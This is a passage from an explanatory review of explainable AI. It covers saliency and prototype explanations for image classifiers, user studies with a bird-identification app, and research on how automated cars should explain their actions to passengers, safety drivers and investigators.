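6. It adds pixels to a masked picture, starting with the most responsible, until the classifier gives the original answer.

The result is always sufficient, but it may contain unnecessary pixels. In a photograph of a person standing in front of a bus, ReX found that the rear tyre was enough for the answer "bus", while the front tyre also needed a small piece of the rear one. In a photograph of a starfish, it found four separate explanations.

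Chockler and colleagues compared ReX with up to eight other methods on four sets of pictures. They used the last step above to extract a sufficient set from every method's ranking, so that the sizes would be comparable. The table gives the average size of that set for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

| Classifier | ReX | Grad-CAM | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, a convolutional network | 3.3% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
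| ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network | 2.9% | 3.4% | 4.9% |
| Vision transformer | 16.9% | 62.8% | 22.5% |

ReX had the smallest explanations for all three classifiers. Its lead over Grad-CAM was small on ConvNeXt but very large on the vision transformer, perhaps partly because Selvaraju and colleagues designed Grad-CAM for convolutional networks. Chockler and colleagues give 3% to 5% as the typical size of a ReX explanation, but this is true only of the two convolutional networks.

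They also measured how fast the classifier's confidence rises as the highest-ranked pixels appear. ReX did best on ResNet50, but LIME did better on the vision transformer for all four sets of pictures. ReX took about 6 seconds per picture, including extracting an explanation, compared with about 4 for Grad-CAM. When they added black patches to photographs, 97% of the area of ReX's explanations for ResNet50 lay outside the patches.

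These results show that ReX finds small regions that are enough for the classifier to label the image, but the researchers didn't test whether people learn anything from them. Someone who sees only a tyre may realise that the classifier can recognise a bus without its body or windows, but still can't tell whether the classifier responded to the tyre's shape, its colour or the road beneath it.

ReX has also exposed faults in medical classifiers, such as the one in CHAI's example that relied on a patient's eyeball. On another brain scan, ReX's explanation largely coincided with the tumour. Because such shortcuts are common, developers often remove eyes and skulls from scans before training. Chockler and colleagues cite a comparison on brain scans in which LIME performed poorly because it works with segments (groups of neighbouring pixels) that had no medical meaning. ReX doesn't need the image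 to be segmented first.

### Predicting a classifier from heat maps

Colin and colleagues tested whether saliency maps help people predict a classifier's answers. In each of three sessions, participants studied five pictures with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new pictures without any explanation. Some participants had seen saliency maps while studying and others had not. The analysis covered about 240 people for each of three tasks:

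- huskies and wolves, with a classifier that relied on the background
- leaves from two plant families that people can't tell apart by shape
- red foxes and kit foxes, with a classifier that often confused them

For the animals, half of the answers shown were wrong, so participants couldn't succeed just by recognising the species. The table gives the share of correct predictions in the last session for two of the six methods tested.

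| Task | No map | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 62.9% | 84.1% | 78.0% |
| Leaves | 78.6% | 82.4% | 86.3% |
| Foxes | 58.8% | 54.1% | 61.4% |

SmoothGrad averages the gradients over several noisy copies of a picture. Over the three sessions, both methods helped significantly with huskies and wolves, and SmoothGrad also helped with leaves. None of the six methods helped significantly with foxes. Another group saw maps of eye-catching regions unrelated to the classifier, which didn't help on any task. The benefit therefore came from information about the classifier, not from having something extra to look at.

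A highlight over snow nearly reveals the rule the biased classifier used, but a highlight over part of a fox is much less useful if that part looks similar in both species. Colin and colleagues found that maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike, which supports their view that people needed to know what the classifier had detected there. But the three tasks also differed in other ways, and they didn't test whether naming the features would have helped with the foxes.

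They also found that more faithful maps weren't more useful, and may even have been slightly less so. Their measure of faithfulness may partly explain this. It removes the highest-ranked pixels first and rates a map as more faithful if the classifier's score drops quickly. Chockler and colleagues object that the score should fall slowly if a picture has several sufficient explanations, as their starfish did, so a good map can be rated poorly.

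### Telling right answers from wrong ones

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations help people notice a classifier's mistakes. They ran 19 studies with 50 people each, mostly using photographs of birds that non-experts find hard to identify. They compared two kinds of heat map, Grad-CAM and BagNet, with two prototype models, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. The prototype models match parts of a new photograph to typical parts of training photographs, such as a wing to a similar wing. Participants saw a model's answer and its explanation, with species names hidden, and judged whether the answer was correct.

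| Bird photographs | Grad-CAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers that people believed | 72.4% | 75.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Wrong answers that people believed | 67.2% | 57.6% | 53.6% | 62.8% |

People believed more than half of the wrong answers with every method. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the habit of looking for support for what one already believes. But every group saw explanations, so the study can't show how much of the belief came from them. The gap between the rows is more informative, at about 20 percentage points for ProtoPNet but only 5 for Grad-CAM, so the prototypes helped people more in telling right answers from wrong ones.

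Another task reversed that order. Participants saw explanations for four possible species and chose the correct one. When the classifier had been right, they succeeded 71.2% of the time with Grad-CAM and 54.5% with ProtoPNet. When it had been wrong, Grad-CAM users succeeded only 26.4% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so they couldn't use the heat maps to correct the classifier.

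Another problem with prototypes is that a model and a person may disagree about which parts look alike. ProtoTree's similarity scores had almost no correlation with people's ratings (0.06). *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that people's fine-grained ratings of vague qualities are unreliable, and that HIVE hid the scores the models use. The experiments may therefore have underestimated prototype methods.

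Despite their results, participants valued explanations. They wanted a model without explanations to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate before they would choose it for low-risk uses, such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk uses. The 2026 study by Truss and colleagues relied on self-ratings, so it can't show whether newer explanations close this gap between liking and understanding.

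### What users of a bird app wanted

Participants in such experiments rarely have a personal reason to care about the answer. For *Help Me Help the AI* (2022), Kim, Watkins and colleagues therefore interviewed 20 people who already used Merlin, an app that identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings. They ranged from beginners to ornithologists, and from people who didn't know Merlin used AI to people who worked with AI every day.

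In a survey, nearly all participants were curious about almost everything, from the training data to the reasons for a single answer, but far fewer would make an effort to find out. Three of the five AI specialists would have contacted the developers or experimented with the data. Three people with an exceptional interest in birds were also keen to learn how Merlin handled difficult cases such as mockingbirds, which imitate other species. One participant with little knowledge of AI preferred not to "ruin the mystique" by finding out.

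The pattern is based on very few people and has exceptions. The researchers list one enthusiast, a recent beginner at birding, both among those keen to learn about the AI and among those who had little interest in how it judged a particular photograph. Interest in birds is different from expertise, so an app that asked only about years of experience would have misjudged this user.

Everyone wanted information that would help them use the app. Many asked how confident it was, and one wanted it to mark where in a recording it detected each species. Fourteen wanted to learn to identify birds themselves. Others wanted to learn how to take photographs that the app could identify more easily. The AI specialists also wanted to report errors to the developers.

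Kim and colleagues then showed the participants four kinds of explanation for three real Merlin identifications, two of which were wrong. The researchers had made the explanations by hand, so they didn't describe how Merlin works.

| Explanation | Typical reactions |
|---|---|
| Heat map | Quick to read, but often "just highlighting the bird" |
| Similar training photographs | Easy to understand, but silent about which features mattered |
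| Named features with numbers | Close to how birders think, but the features were too general and the numbers confusing |
| Matched parts (prototypes) | The favourite of 14 people, though cluttered and sometimes ambiguous |

One participant said of the heat maps, "Yes it's important, but why was it important?" Another feared that a convincing explanation of a wrong answer would teach beginners to misidentify the bird. That fear is reasonable, since people in HIVE believed more than half of the wrong answers.

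The preference for matched parts calls for some caution because the researchers chose the matches themselves, and a real model might pair parts that look unrelated to a birder. Their proposed design reduces the clutter by first showing only boxes on the user's photograph. Tapping a box would open the matching part from another photograph and a short description, such as "white stripes across the folded wing". Scores would be optional, and experts and users would help remove unhelpful parts such as feet.

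### One photograph for three readers

In *The State of Post-Hoc Local XAI Techniques for Image Processing*, Leong, Keoh and Li (2024) repeat Ehsan and Riedl's question, "explainable to whom?" The invented explanations below answer this question for the photograph of the marsh wren, assuming that the app can detect named features.

| Reader | Purpose | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Novice birder | Learn to recognise the bird | A box around the head, labelled "white stripe above the eye", next to a clear picture of the same feature. "The reeds also affected this answer, so check for the stripe." |
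| Expert birder | Check a difficult identification | "Marsh wren 80%, house wren 12%. The white eyebrow and streaked back favour marsh wren. With the reeds masked, marsh wren falls to 48%." |
| Developer | Find faults in the classifier | The scores for all four masks, and the most similar training photographs, nearly all of which show reeds |

The novice gets a region and a named feature, the expert gets a contrast with a similar species, and the developer gets training examples. All three explanations mention the reeds. Omitting them would simplify the novice's explanation, but she would think that the app had recognised the bird from its markings alone.

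The masking results don't justify the label "white stripe above the eye", because they show only that something about the head mattered. The app would need a model that detects the stripe and uses it, such as the concept bottleneck model that Koh and colleagues trained on birds. A label copied from a field guide would describe marsh wrens correctly, but the classifier might not have used the stripe to identify the bird.

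### Letting users redraw the regions

Users could also check such a label if the app let them redraw the segments used in an explanation. LIME relies on a separate program to divide the picture into segments, grouping pixels by qualities such as colour and texture. These segments may not match the parts a birder would name. Sokol and Flach's credit assistant let people choose which facts an explanation should involve, and redrawing segments would give users similar control over explanations of pictures.

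Suppose the expert splits the wren's head into the eyebrow and the bill, and the app masks each in turn. Masking the eyebrow lowers the score only from 0.80 to 0.76, an importance of 0.05, while masking the bill lowers it to 0.36, an importance of 0.55. The expert can now see that the classifier relied mainly on the bill, which she could not have learned from a heat map over the whole head. An explanation that credited the eyebrow would therefore be wrong.

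A user who redraws the segments and outlines only the parts of the bird she considers important would never discover the effect of the reeds, so the app should keep the rest of the picture as a segment and report its importance too. Leong and colleagues also note that methods such as LIME can give different explanations when run twice on the same input. The app should repeat the calculation several times before and after the change, or the user may mistake random variation for the effect of her new outline.

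New outlines change the explanation but not the classifier. To improve the classifier as well, one of the AI specialists in the Merlin study suggested letting users tap any piece of the tree that the app had matched to part of a bird and mark it "not a part of the bird". The developers could then review these corrections and use them in training. This would suit novices better than redrawing outlines, because recognising a branch takes less knowledge of birds than finding where a wren's eyebrow ends.

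## Explaining automated driving

An explanation can contain only what people have time to take in, however much they know about cars or AI. A birder can spend ten minutes redrawing the regions of a photograph, but a passenger whose automated car brakes hard has a few seconds to learn why. A safety driver, who sits behind the wheel in case the software fails, may have less than a second to decide whether to take over. If the stop causes a crash, an investigator may study it for months.

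### Who needs an explanation of a drive

*Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) divides the recipients of explanations into end users (including people outside the car), developers and technicians, and regulators and insurers. The times below are rough estimates.

| Recipient | Time available | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger | Seconds | What the car is doing and why |
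| Safety driver | A second or less | Where the hazard is and whether to take over |
| Pedestrian or cyclist | A second or two | Whether the car will stop |
| Engineer | Days or weeks | What the software detected, in this case and in similar ones |
| Accident investigator | Months | What the software detected, predicted and did, moment by moment |
| Regulator | Months, mostly before approval | How the whole system behaves and how its developers tested it |

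Pedestrians can't hear explanations given inside a car, so some designers put signals on the outside. In one experiment in the survey, people trusted an automated car more and stepped off the kerb sooner when a display showed its status and what it was about to do. Showing only the status could make them trust the car too much. In other experiments, pedestrians crossed with little hesitation in front of an ordinary car with a hidden driver, although its motion was the only signal. Seeing a car slow down may therefore be enough for many pedestrians. However, a European study found that hiding the driver did change how pedestrians behaved.

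The investigator's needs are clearest in the "Molly problem", an example from the International Telecommunication Union. A self-driving car with nobody inside hits a girl called Molly as she crosses the road, and there are no witnesses. Omeiza and colleagues want investigators to be able to find out whether the software detected Molly, how confident it was, where it predicted she would go, and which other manoeuvres it considered. Investigators can find this out only if the car recorded the information at the time.

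Investigators can't get every answer from a recorder, however. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, point out that developers may accept more false detections of pedestrians so that the software misses fewer real pedestrians. If an investigator asks why the software ignored a faint detection, part of the answer may be a choice the developers made years earlier, which they have to explain.

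### Before or after the action

In *Look who's talking now*, Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019) tested when an automated car should explain its actions to the person in the driver's seat. Their 32 participants each took four drives of six to eight minutes in a simulator that drove itself. Every drive included three unexpected events, such as a police car approaching from behind. On one drive, the car gave no explanations. On the other three, a voice explained each action seven seconds beforehand, explained it within a second afterwards, or explained the hazard and then asked for permission to act.

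People trusted the car significantly more when it explained its actions in advance than when it stayed silent (p = 0.013), explained them afterwards (p = 0.018) or asked for permission (p = 0.04). Taking together the two drives in which the car explained itself before or after it acted, people trusted the car no more than in the silent drive. Anxiety and mental workload did not differ significantly between any of the four drives. People thought the car was less intelligent when it asked for permission than when it announced its plans.

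The evidence for advance explanations is weaker than these p-values suggest, because each kind of explanation was used for different events. For example, the car gave advance notice of an oversized vehicle and heavy traffic, but when a truck stopped abruptly, it explained its reaction only afterwards. Some of the difference in trust may therefore be due to the events themselves rather than the explanations.

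Building trust is also only one reason to explain a decision. Du and colleagues describe an earlier study by Körber and others in which explanations given after the car asked the driver to take over did not significantly raise trust, but did make people feel they understood the reasons better. A late explanation may still be worth giving to someone who wants to understand what happened.

At 50 km/h, a car covers 97 metres in seven seconds. The software can therefore announce a detour or a traffic jam seven seconds ahead, but not a child who steps out from behind a van.

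### What the car is doing, or why

In *Why did my car just do that?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014) studied drivers who still had to steer. In four groups, 64 students drove a 12-kilometre course in a simulated car that braked by itself when it met an obstacle. About a second before it braked, a voice told one group what the car was about to do ("Car is braking"), another group why ("Obstacle ahead"), and a third group both. The fourth group heard no message.

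Drivers who heard only "Car is braking" drove worst, running over the edge of the road an average of 2.81 times. Those who heard both the action and the reason did so 1.06 times, the best result of the four groups, but they also felt the most negative about the drive. Koo and colleagues suggest that "Car is braking" led drivers to leave responsibility to the car, and that the longer message gave drivers too much to take in. Drivers who heard a reason, with or without the action, rated the car more favourably.

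The safety result needs replication. Koo and colleagues compared six measures of driving, including collisions and missed stop signs, and only the road-edge count differed significantly. Its p-value of about 0.011 narrowly misses the threshold set by a strict correction for six tests. Still, a designer who asked drivers which message they liked would probably have dropped the one associated with the safest driving. Passengers don't steer, so the message they like more may be the better one for them.

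### When the explanation is wrong

An automated car can give a wrong explanation for correct driving. Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, showed 232 people short videos of a simulated car in traffic. Each person watched nine scenes three times, with the same driving but a different explanation each time. When the car braked for a pedestrian, for example, the accurate explanation was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." The second version changed the pedestrian to a cyclist. The third, "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road," also got the action wrong.

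| | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the explanation, out of 10 | 6.4 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Comfort relying on the car, out of 10 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Confidence in its driving, out of 10 | 5.2 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| Would rely on the car rather than take control | 37% | 24% | 16% |

Errors in the explanations lowered confidence in the driving even though the driving was the same. They lowered it more when the wrong action would have caused a crash, such as a turn into oncoming traffic. The loss of confidence surprised Kaufman and colleagues, but it may be reasonable. A car that reports a cyclist where there is a pedestrian may have a fault in its detection system, and the passenger can't tell whether the same system controls the brakes. She is right to worry if it does, but if a separate program writes the explanations, the error is little evidence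 about the driving.

Every video had an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether an accurate explanation is better than none, or how much worse a wrong one is than none. Watching the same scene three times may also have drawn participants' attention to the errors.

Vague explanations can avoid such errors. A car that announces only "a vehicle" can't confuse a van with a bus. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024) tested this in *A Transparency Paradox?* with 39 people who rode in a virtual-reality car. On one ride, the spoken explanations were vague enough to hide the software's mistakes in identifying objects. On the other two, they were specific and revealed a few mistakes on one ride and many on the other.

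People felt less safe and more anxious when specific explanations revealed many mistakes than when they revealed few. They also thought more about taking control than they did with vague explanations. But specificity alone did not significantly affect how safe people felt. *Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving* (2023) likewise found that vague and specific explanations both made people feel safer, with no significant difference between them. It also had 39 participants and may describe the same experiment, so the two papers shouldn't count as independent evidence.

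The choice between vague and specific explanations depends on what the recipient can do about a mistake. A passenger may gain nothing from hearing that the software mistook a van for a bus if the car would have stopped for either. A safety driver needs to know when the software is misinterpreting the road, and vague explanations would hide this. Vague explanations are also a poor choice for passengers if the mistakes are dangerous, because they would keep passengers calm when they ought to get out of the car.

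### Speech or a display

Passengers read, talk or look at their phones, so they may miss anything that appears only on a screen. Omeiza and colleagues used speech in their virtual car for this reason. An experiment on coaching suggests that speech is less suited to showing exactly where something is.

In *Effects of multimodal explanations for autonomous driving on driving performance*, Kaufman, Costa and Kimani (2024) recruited 41 licensed drivers who had never raced. The participants drove a simulated race track, watched an AI coach drive it, and then drove it again. The coach mainly taught the racing line, the path that lets a car take the bends fastest. It gave directions such as "Move the car to the left edge of the track", and some groups also heard the reason, for instance that moving left would widen the next turn.

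| Group | Change in distance from the racing line, compared with no explanation |
|---|---|
| Spoken directions | About 0.3 metres closer |
| Spoken directions and spoken reasons | No significant difference |
| Line drawn on the track and spoken reasons | About 0.3 metres closer |

The group that heard only spoken directions improved less in top speed and acceleration than the group without explanations, perhaps because they concentrated on their position. This did not happen in the group with the drawn line. People who heard both directions and reasons called the instruction "overwhelming", although they did not rate their mental workload significantly higher than the other groups did.

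The drawn line was also more precise than the words, since "the left edge" doesn't specify how far to go. Its advantage may come as much from that precision as from being a picture. With 10 or 11 people per group, the study can't separate the two. The participants were also learners who had about eight minutes of instruction, far more than a passenger gets when a car brakes.

Trust in the coach rose by similar amounts in all the groups, including the one that received no explanations. Watching a car drive well may have been enough to increase trust.

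### Every manoeuvre or only the surprising ones

In Koo's and Du's experiments, the car explained only unexpected events. In Omeiza and colleagues' study, the virtual car also explained routine ones, with sentences such as "Moving because traffic light is green on my lane." None of these experiments compared the two policies, but the results on errors give a reason for the car to say less.

Suppose a car makes 60 manoeuvres on a 20-minute trip through a city, and each explanation takes four seconds and has a 5% chance of being wrong. Explaining all of them would take four minutes and produce about three wrong explanations per trip. Explaining only the four most surprising manoeuvres would take 16 seconds and produce about one wrong explanation every five trips. The actual reduction in errors would probably be smaller, because surprising situations are harder for the software to describe correctly.

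The software also has to predict what will surprise someone. A passenger who is watching the road can see why the car has stopped at a crossing, while one who is reading may be startled. Omeiza, Webb and colleagues suggest that passengers should be able to ask for an explanation as soon as the car does something they object to. A "Why?" button would cover surprises that the software failed to predict. The survey describes a phone app that explains the main moments of a trip afterwards, although in a test the explanations did not improve the experience of the ride.

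### Explaining by purpose

People often explain a driver's actions by their purpose, such as letting someone cross. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025) tested whether people explain automated cars' actions the same way. The researchers made 14 short animations seen from above. In one, a ball rolls into the road from behind a truck, and a blue car brakes sharply before a child appears.

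First, 54 people described what the blue car did, explained how its actions served its goal, explained what had influenced it, and described changes to the scene that would have made it act differently. Then 382 other people rated all but the plain descriptions. They preferred both the answers about goals and the answers about influences to the answers about changes, by almost the same margin. But whichever question an explanation answered, people rated it higher the more it seemed to mention the car's goals or intentions, and this was the best predictor of both quality and trust. Even among the plain descriptions, 38% included a purpose.

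These results are weaker evidence against counterfactual explanations than they appear. The people who wrote the counterfactuals were asked only to change the scene, but the raters judged how well the result explained the car's behaviour. The ratings also measured satisfaction, whereas earlier experiments that Gyevnar and colleagues cite found that counterfactuals helped people predict what simpler systems would do. The raters also preferred longer explanations, but they were not in a moving car, so this preference may not hold for people who are.

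Half of the writers believed that a person was driving the blue car and half believed that it drove itself, and this made no difference to the ratings. However, the rating questions called it a self-driving car for everyone, so the study can't show whether readers want explanations to give the driver's purpose more when the driver is a person than when it is software.

Designers have difficulty explaining a car's actions in terms of purpose because sensors don't record purposes. Sensors might record a small round object crossing the lane at two metres per second, from which a program can produce "Braking because an object entered the lane." It can truthfully produce "Braking in case a child follows the ball" only if the planning software had predicted a child. If the software had merely learned to brake for moving objects, the second explanation would be more satisfying but false. Gyevnar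 and colleagues note that there is no straightforward way to get a purpose out of SHAP, and that systems that plan towards explicit goals are easier to explain in terms of purpose.

### How a car produces its reasons

Good drivers can already explain themselves as they go. In commentary driving, which learners and experts both practise, drivers say aloud what they notice and what they intend to do. Omeiza, Anjomshoae and colleagues (2022), in *From Spoken Thoughts to Automated Driving Commentary*, took a research vehicle onto city streets to collect data for an automated version. The program behind the virtual-reality experiment belongs to the same line of work:

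1. A decision tree, trained on labelled driving data, predicts the car's action from the objects around it.
2. The program compares this prediction with the simulator's record of what the car did.
3. If the two agree, it follows the path through the tree that led to the prediction and keeps the conditions that mattered most.
4. It puts these into a template, such as "Stopping because cyclist stopped on my lane."
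5. If the two disagree, fixed rules choose a reason from the simulator's record of the scene.

The tree predicts the driving but doesn't control it, so the driving software may have braked for something else. *Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, 2022) reports that a model of this kind predicted the right action in 75% of test cases. A real car could detect the other 25% by comparing each prediction with what it did. But the rules in the last step use a perfect record of the scene, which a real car doesn't have. The researchers also edited some of the explanations and their timing by hand before passengers heard them.

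Another method is to train a network on explanations written by people. The survey by Omeiza, Webb and colleagues describes a system by Kim and others in which one neural network turns video of the road into commands to accelerate or change course. A second network produces a sentence explaining the command, along with a heat map. It learned to do this from BDD-X, a collection of driving videos with written explanations. Most such collections contain only camera footage of the scene outside the car, not the state of the driving software. Omeiza, Webb and colleagues therefore question how faithful explanations learned from them can be. A network could learn that people usually write "because the light is red" when a car stops at a junction, and produce that sentence even when the software stopped for the car in front.

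Some newer driving models generate written reasons while they plan. This brings the explanation closer to the decision, but the reasons can still be incomplete and need testing. Checking that the words match the manoeuvre isn't enough. If a model outputs "Braking for the cyclist" and brakes, both the words and the braking could be responses to the brake lights ahead. In a simulator, engineers can remove the cyclist and leave everything else unchanged. If the model still brakes just as hard, the cyclist wasn't necessary for the decision. Engineers can then remove the brake lights to see whether those were necessary.

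### Differences between passengers and situations

In the study of explanation errors, people who said they knew more about automated vehicles were more comfortable relying on the car (a correlation of 0.38), and so were those who already trusted such vehicles (0.52). Kaufman and colleagues recommend personalised explanations partly on this basis. But everyone saw the same three kinds of explanation, so the correlations don't show who needed a different one.

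People were also less willing to rely on the car in scenes they considered dangerous and more willing in scenes they considered difficult to drive, perhaps because they doubted they could do better themselves. The dangerous scenes were usually also the difficult ones, which makes the separate effects of danger and difficulty hard to estimate. The 2021 survey describes another simulator study, by Ha and others, in which people who perceived a high risk trusted the car most when it gave the cause of its action. A car could give reasons only when the risk is high, which wouldn't require knowing anything about its passengers.

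Adapting to a passenger's anxiety would be harder. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues tracked their participants' eyes and found no significant link between where people looked and how anxious they felt. Tracking passengers' eyes would intrude on them and, on this evidence, reveal little about their anxiety.

The experiments on passengers and drivers described here used simulators or videos, as did Silva and colleagues' test of an assistant that adapted the format of its explanations. The participants were in no physical danger, and passengers in real traffic may worry more or listen less. A setting with the options "silent", "brief" and "detailed" would let passengers choose how much the car explains until an experiment on the road shows that the car can choose well for them.

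### One sudden stop, explained three ways

In this invented example, a car is passing a parked van at 30 km/h when a cyclist rides out from behind it, 12 metres ahead. The software starts braking after 0.2 seconds, and the car stops 1.2 seconds later, having travelled 6.6 metres. The software could not have given a warning seven seconds ahead, because the cyclist was still hidden, and the car stopped before a voice could have finished a sentence.

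| Recipient | When | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger | Just after the stop | "Stopped for a cyclist." The screen marks the cyclist. |
| Safety driver | Before, during and after | On the approach: "View blocked by van." During braking: a warning tone and a light on the cyclist's side. Afterwards: "Cyclist crossing. Waiting for a clear road." |
| Investigator | Months later, because a car behind ran into this one | 0.0 s: unidentified object, 12 m ahead. 0.2 s: full braking. 0.5 s: object identified as a cyclist, confidence 0.91. 1.4 s: stationary, 5.4 m from the object's first position. The record also includes the video, the other manoeuvres the software considered and its estimate of their risks. |

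The explanation about the van is the most useful one for the safety driver because it comes early enough for her to cover the brake. The passenger could not act on it and might find it alarming.

The passenger's explanation is also slightly inaccurate, because the car braked for an unidentified object and recognised the cyclist 0.3 seconds later. The difference hardly matters to a passenger who wants to know why the car braked hard, but the investigator needs to know about it because the software might have braked just as hard for an empty cardboard box. The investigator will also want to know why the car was travelling at 30 km/h. At 50 km/h, with the same reaction time and brakes, it would have needed 16.6 metres to stop and would have reached the cyclist's path while still moving. If an engineer set the limit for passing parked vans, the log can show that the car obeyed it, but the engineer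 has to explain why the limit was 30 km/h.
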